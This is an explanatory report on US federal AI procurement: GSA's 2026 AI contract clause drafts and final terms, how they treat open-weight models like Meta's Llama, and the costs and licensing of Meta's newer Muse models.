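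Many federal tasks do not require the most capable model. According to Mozilla, the best open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but closed models lead on longer ones. The chief executive of the software company DevRev told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier models on the company's own test of office tasks. Summarizing public comments, sorting letters, searching manuals and drafting routine replies are work of this kind. The staff who sorted replies to the "Fork in the Road" email managed with Llama 2, which was already old.

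A frontier model is worth paying for when the work is long and difficult, such as rewriting an old benefits system or doing research at a national laboratory. Cyber defense may be the clearest case, because defenders have to match whatever model the attacker has. A model three months behind the frontier summarizes public comments just as well, but it could leave a security team unable to find a flaw that an attacker can already exploit.

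### Motive

Critics have also asked whether companies make these offers to win political favor. A Reuters interviewer asked GSA's Josh Gruenbaum whether technology executives were offering discounts to gain President Trump's approval. "It's not about currying favor," Gruenbaum replied, according to The American Bazaar's summary of the interview. He described the offers as a joint effort for the country's benefit. Gruenbaum was better placed to explain GSA's reasons than the companies'.

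Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggests that the companies making these offers want a foothold in federal agencies more than revenue this year. This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which could charge for renewals, better than it fits Meta, which had no Llama subscription to sell. Meta stood to gain mainly in reputation and in political support for open models, which Meyer had identified as part of its motive for the 2024 military offer. The arrangement cost Meta little, and no public evidence shows that it received anything in exchange.

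The Anthropic case nevertheless makes the question harder to dismiss. If the California court is right that the administration punished a supplier for criticizing it, other suppliers have a reason to seek the administration's favor even if no one asks them to. Tillipman asked in Axios' *AI+ Government*, "What kind of business partner does the government want to be?"

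## New contract rules and Meta's move to Muse in 2026

In 2026 GSA wrote a standard AI contract clause, 552.239-7001, mainly for hosted services, where a supplier runs the model and handles the government's data. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download does neither, and GSA took two public drafts and a final revision to decide what obligations such a company has to the government.

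### The March draft

GSA issued the first of these drafts on March 6, 2026, alongside an update to the Schedule, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered AI of every kind. Under its terms, the government would own whatever its employees put into a system and whatever the system produced, and suppliers could not train models on either. Suppliers would also have to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep their staff from reading government data unless strictly necessary.

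The draft would also give the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". These terms were close to the Defense Department's demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The dispute over that demand had led to the president's ban a week earlier. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model that refused tasks.

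Two of its provisions caused trouble for open models. One limited contractors to American AI and banned any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Llama is American, but the free software people use to run it has contributors in many countries. Kramarczyk and Robbins list the ban's effect on open-source data and research among industry's main complaints.

The other provision made contractors responsible for the compliance of a "service provider," which the draft defined as an outside entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" an AI system. Meta appears to have met this definition because it licenses Llama. If so, a small firm that built a tool on Llama would have been responsible for Meta's compliance with rules Meta had never agreed to.

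### The June draft

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes it as a draft for comment, although several law firms called it a proposed rule. GSA might follow the draft with either formal rulemaking or a quicker change to its own policy.

The new draft was narrower. It applied only to large language models that process government data and excluded models built into common products such as word processors. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft limited the government's license to the work described in the contract. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a requirement that contractors "maximize" their use of models that American companies develop, manage and operate. Contractors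 could still use incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if these brought no security risk or foreign control.

The June draft, however, went further than the March one on responsibility. It sorted suppliers into four roles and gave each its own duties, which the contractor had to pass down (known as flowdown). The definitions below come from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the examples show how they would probably have applied to a chatbot that uses Llama through Amazon's cloud.

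| Role in the June draft | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the model | Meta |
| System operator | Hosts and runs the model | Amazon |
| System integrator | Configures the model for a particular use | The contractor |
| Service provider | Delivers the finished application to the government | The contractor |

The words "makes available" would have made Meta a developer under the clause, even though it had no contract and would never see the data. The contractor would have needed either an agreement passing the clause's requirements on to Meta or a statement from Meta that it had carried them out. But Meta had little reason to sign either document, since it earns nothing when a contractor downloads Llama and its license disclaims any warranty. A contractor that could get neither would have had to choose another model.

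### Nvidia's and Palantir's objections

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft were particularly concerned about open and third-party models.

Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, objected that the draft put duties on publishers of open models even though they might never receive government data. Nvidia argued that these publishers could not meet the duties, so the draft would shut their models out of government contracts. Andrews proposed a different rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because it publishes open models and sells chips that run other companies' models.

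Palantir, which sells a data platform on which customers can use other companies' models, objected to what it called "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform company could answer for models it does not control. It also argued that GSA had no authority to make such a government-wide rule and asked the agency to withdraw the draft.

Each company had a good point about its own position, but GSA could not fully accept both. If the publisher is not responsible because it never sees the data, and the platform is not responsible because it did not build the model, then no supplier answers for what the model does and the agency would carry that risk alone. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, suggested as a partial answer that contractors should be responsible for what they control. A platform company cannot guarantee that a model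 is neutral, but it can choose which model to offer, test it and decide who sees the prompts.

### The clause GSA issued

GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own acquisition regulation before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. It took effect on October 19. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

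The clause now applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

GSA dropped the four roles and largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The requirements flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data, according to Wiley. The clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". A publisher that only posts model weights online does not appear to meet the second condition.

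Palantir got less of what it wanted. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and it can show compliance through flowdown terms in its subcontracts, signed statements and records of its checks. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor with a $400,000 order would owe at most $100,000.

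The issued rules also drop most of the language on the "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order on the AI models that agencies may buy. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, though they must still supply documents about their testing against the principles on request. "Hallelujah," Jessica Tillipman told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said could mean almost anything.

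### Where open-weight models stand

The clause distinguishes fully open models, whose code and datasets the public can inspect, from open-weight models such as Llama. Wiley and Will both report that, for fully open models and open-source components, a contractor need not pass down the requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control. Will adds that open-weight models do not get this exemption.

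Llama could not qualify as an open-source component either, because the clause defines that term as software that any party may use, modify and redistribute, and Meta's license restricts some uses. GSA had called Llama "open source" when it announced the arrangement in 2025, but a year later its contract definitions put Llama in a different category, much as the Open Source Initiative had argued they should.

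GSA may have made this distinction because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made, whereas a developer could hide a flaw in weights that nobody else can reproduce. In June it had asked whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled changes that "could covertly affect" government data or decisions. The reasoning is sound but limited, because a hidden flaw would still be very difficult to find in a huge public dataset. The exemption may also rarely apply, because GSA requires the datasets themselves, and none of the releases that Mozilla examined met even the Open Source Initiative's looser standard.

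### A contractor's tool built on Llama

If a contractor sells an agency a tool that uses Llama to answer questions about benefits rules, the clause applies because the model is a material feature and employees will enter government data. The analysis below is inferred from the clause's definitions, not taken from GSA guidance.

If the contractor runs Llama on its own servers, Meta receives no government data and is not a subcontractor, and the contractor itself owes the duties. If the contractor rents Llama from Amazon, Amazon handles the data, so the contractor must pass the clause down to Amazon, including the foreign-control requirements, since Llama is only open-weight.

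Those requirements should cause little difficulty for an American model but could cause a great deal for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, even if Amazon ran it entirely in the United States and its developer never saw a prompt. GSA therefore followed Nvidia's principle only in part. The clause binds companies that handle data, but who developed a model still affects whether those companies can use it.

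The contractor must also be able to explain its product. It can test Llama for accuracy and configure it to admit uncertainty, but it cannot document choices Meta made in training and never published. Contractors also have seven days to tell the agency about a change that makes a model's answers substantially more biased or less truthful. This duty is easier to meet with a downloaded model like Llama, because its weights don't change unless the contractor changes them.

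The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including ones that a user accepts by clicking. But Meta is not a party to the contract, so the clause probably cannot take away Meta's rights against the contractor under its license. If the agency wanted to use the tool for military planning, the contractor would still need Meta's permission.

### An agency that downloads Llama itself

The clause doesn't apply when an agency downloads Llama from Meta and runs it on government servers because there is no contract to put it in, as with the 2013 rule on indemnities.

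The agency loses little protection for its data, because Meta never receives that data. But no one has to warn the agency about a newly discovered flaw or share the cost of removing a system that fails, and nothing overrides the terms its employee accepted. If the agency hired a firm to install and run the model, the clause would probably apply to that firm, because the agency would be buying a working system.

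The clause therefore gives agencies another reason to get Llama through a paid contract. It also makes those contracts more demanding for contractors, who may prefer a hosted model whose developer will sign the paperwork.

### From Llama to Muse

While GSA was revising the clause, Meta moved to a new family of models. Its last Llama release was Llama 4, in April 2025, more than five months before the OneGov announcement. The first model in the new family, Muse Spark, was closed, so agencies could not download it. Meta has also published weights for a small model, Muse Glimmer. On October 15, 2026, it released Muse Spark Open, a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters.

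Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computing per answer, but the computers must still hold all of them in memory. At two bytes each, the weights take up 1,632 GB and need at least 21 accelerators with 80 GB apiece. At an assumed $3 an hour per accelerator, one copy would cost about $552,000 a year to run, against about $53,000 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Storing each parameter in one byte would cut this to 11 accelerators and about $289,000, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Few offices could justify that expense for summarizing letters, so most agencies that wanted the larger Muse model would have to rent it.

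Muse also has its own license, so an agency cannot rely on its lawyers' review of the Llama terms. The license has a $20 million revenue threshold, and secondary accounts differ on how it works. An agency has no commercial revenue, but the threshold could affect it through its suppliers, because many of the contractors and cloud companies that might supply Muse earn far more than $20 million. The Llama licenses set a much higher threshold, requiring separate permission from Meta only if a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

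The 2025 announcements covered Llama by name, and neither GSA nor Meta appears to have publicly extended the arrangement to Muse. Unless GSA has privately told agencies otherwise, its assurance about "federal requirements" does not cover the newer models, so an agency would have to test them itself or rely on a host's approvals.

An agency can keep using an existing Llama system after Meta's move to Muse, because the license has no expiry date. It can also keep updating the software around the model. But the model's answers will not reflect laws or programs that postdate its training unless the agency supplies the documents, and Meta may not publish a corrected version if researchers find a new way to manipulate the model. An agency that rents Llama has less control over how long it can use a model, because the host can withdraw an old one when too few customers use it.

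Replacing Llama with Muse would also take more work than moving to a newer Llama version. Muse Spark Open will not fit on equipment bought for a 70-billion-parameter model, and Muse Glimmer may not be able to handle the same tasks. The agency would have to repeat its legal review, tests and security approval. Given that effort, it might as well compare Muse with open models from other American companies, such as Amazon's Ergo.

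### OneGov's prices and the state of the offer

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced their $1 offers with charges based on use. OpenAI agreed to the change in September 2026. Anthropic extended its old offer to the end of October, then agreed to a 40% discount on per-token prices with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA made this deal while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Google kept its $0.47 price until November 15, and no replacement had been announced as of late October.

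The new prices make Llama's costs worth comparing again, because an agency that pays for every token might save money by hosting its own model. However, the discount reduces those potential savings. If the list price were $1 per million tokens, 40% off would raise the break-even point for one copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from about 28,800 documents a day to 48,000.

Llama's cost is easier to predict. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that buyers struggle to forecast usage-based charges because vendors are not open about how they count tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, said a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. If an agency ran Llama on its own servers, those users would slow the system for their colleagues but not add to the cost.

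GSA's AI purchasing pages dated February 27 and November 25, 2026, list offers from other vendors but not from Meta. This does not show that Meta's arrangement with GSA has ended, because the pages help agencies place orders and there was never anything to order from Meta. Government users might be able to check its status in GSA's restricted sheet of OneGov details, but there appears to be no public notice withdrawing the Llama offer. Even if GSA did withdraw it, agencies could still download Llama on Meta's ordinary terms.

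For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether agencies responded to the offer. GSA can count orders for its other AI offers, but it gets no purchasing record when an agency downloads Llama from Meta's website. There also appears to be no public count of federal Llama users since September 2025. Individual systems are most likely to appear in the inventories that agencies publish of their AI uses. But an entry naming Llama would not by itself connect the system to OneGov, since agencies were using the model before the arrangement and could have continued without it. A record showing that an agency relied on GSA's checks when it approved a Llama system would be stronger evidence.
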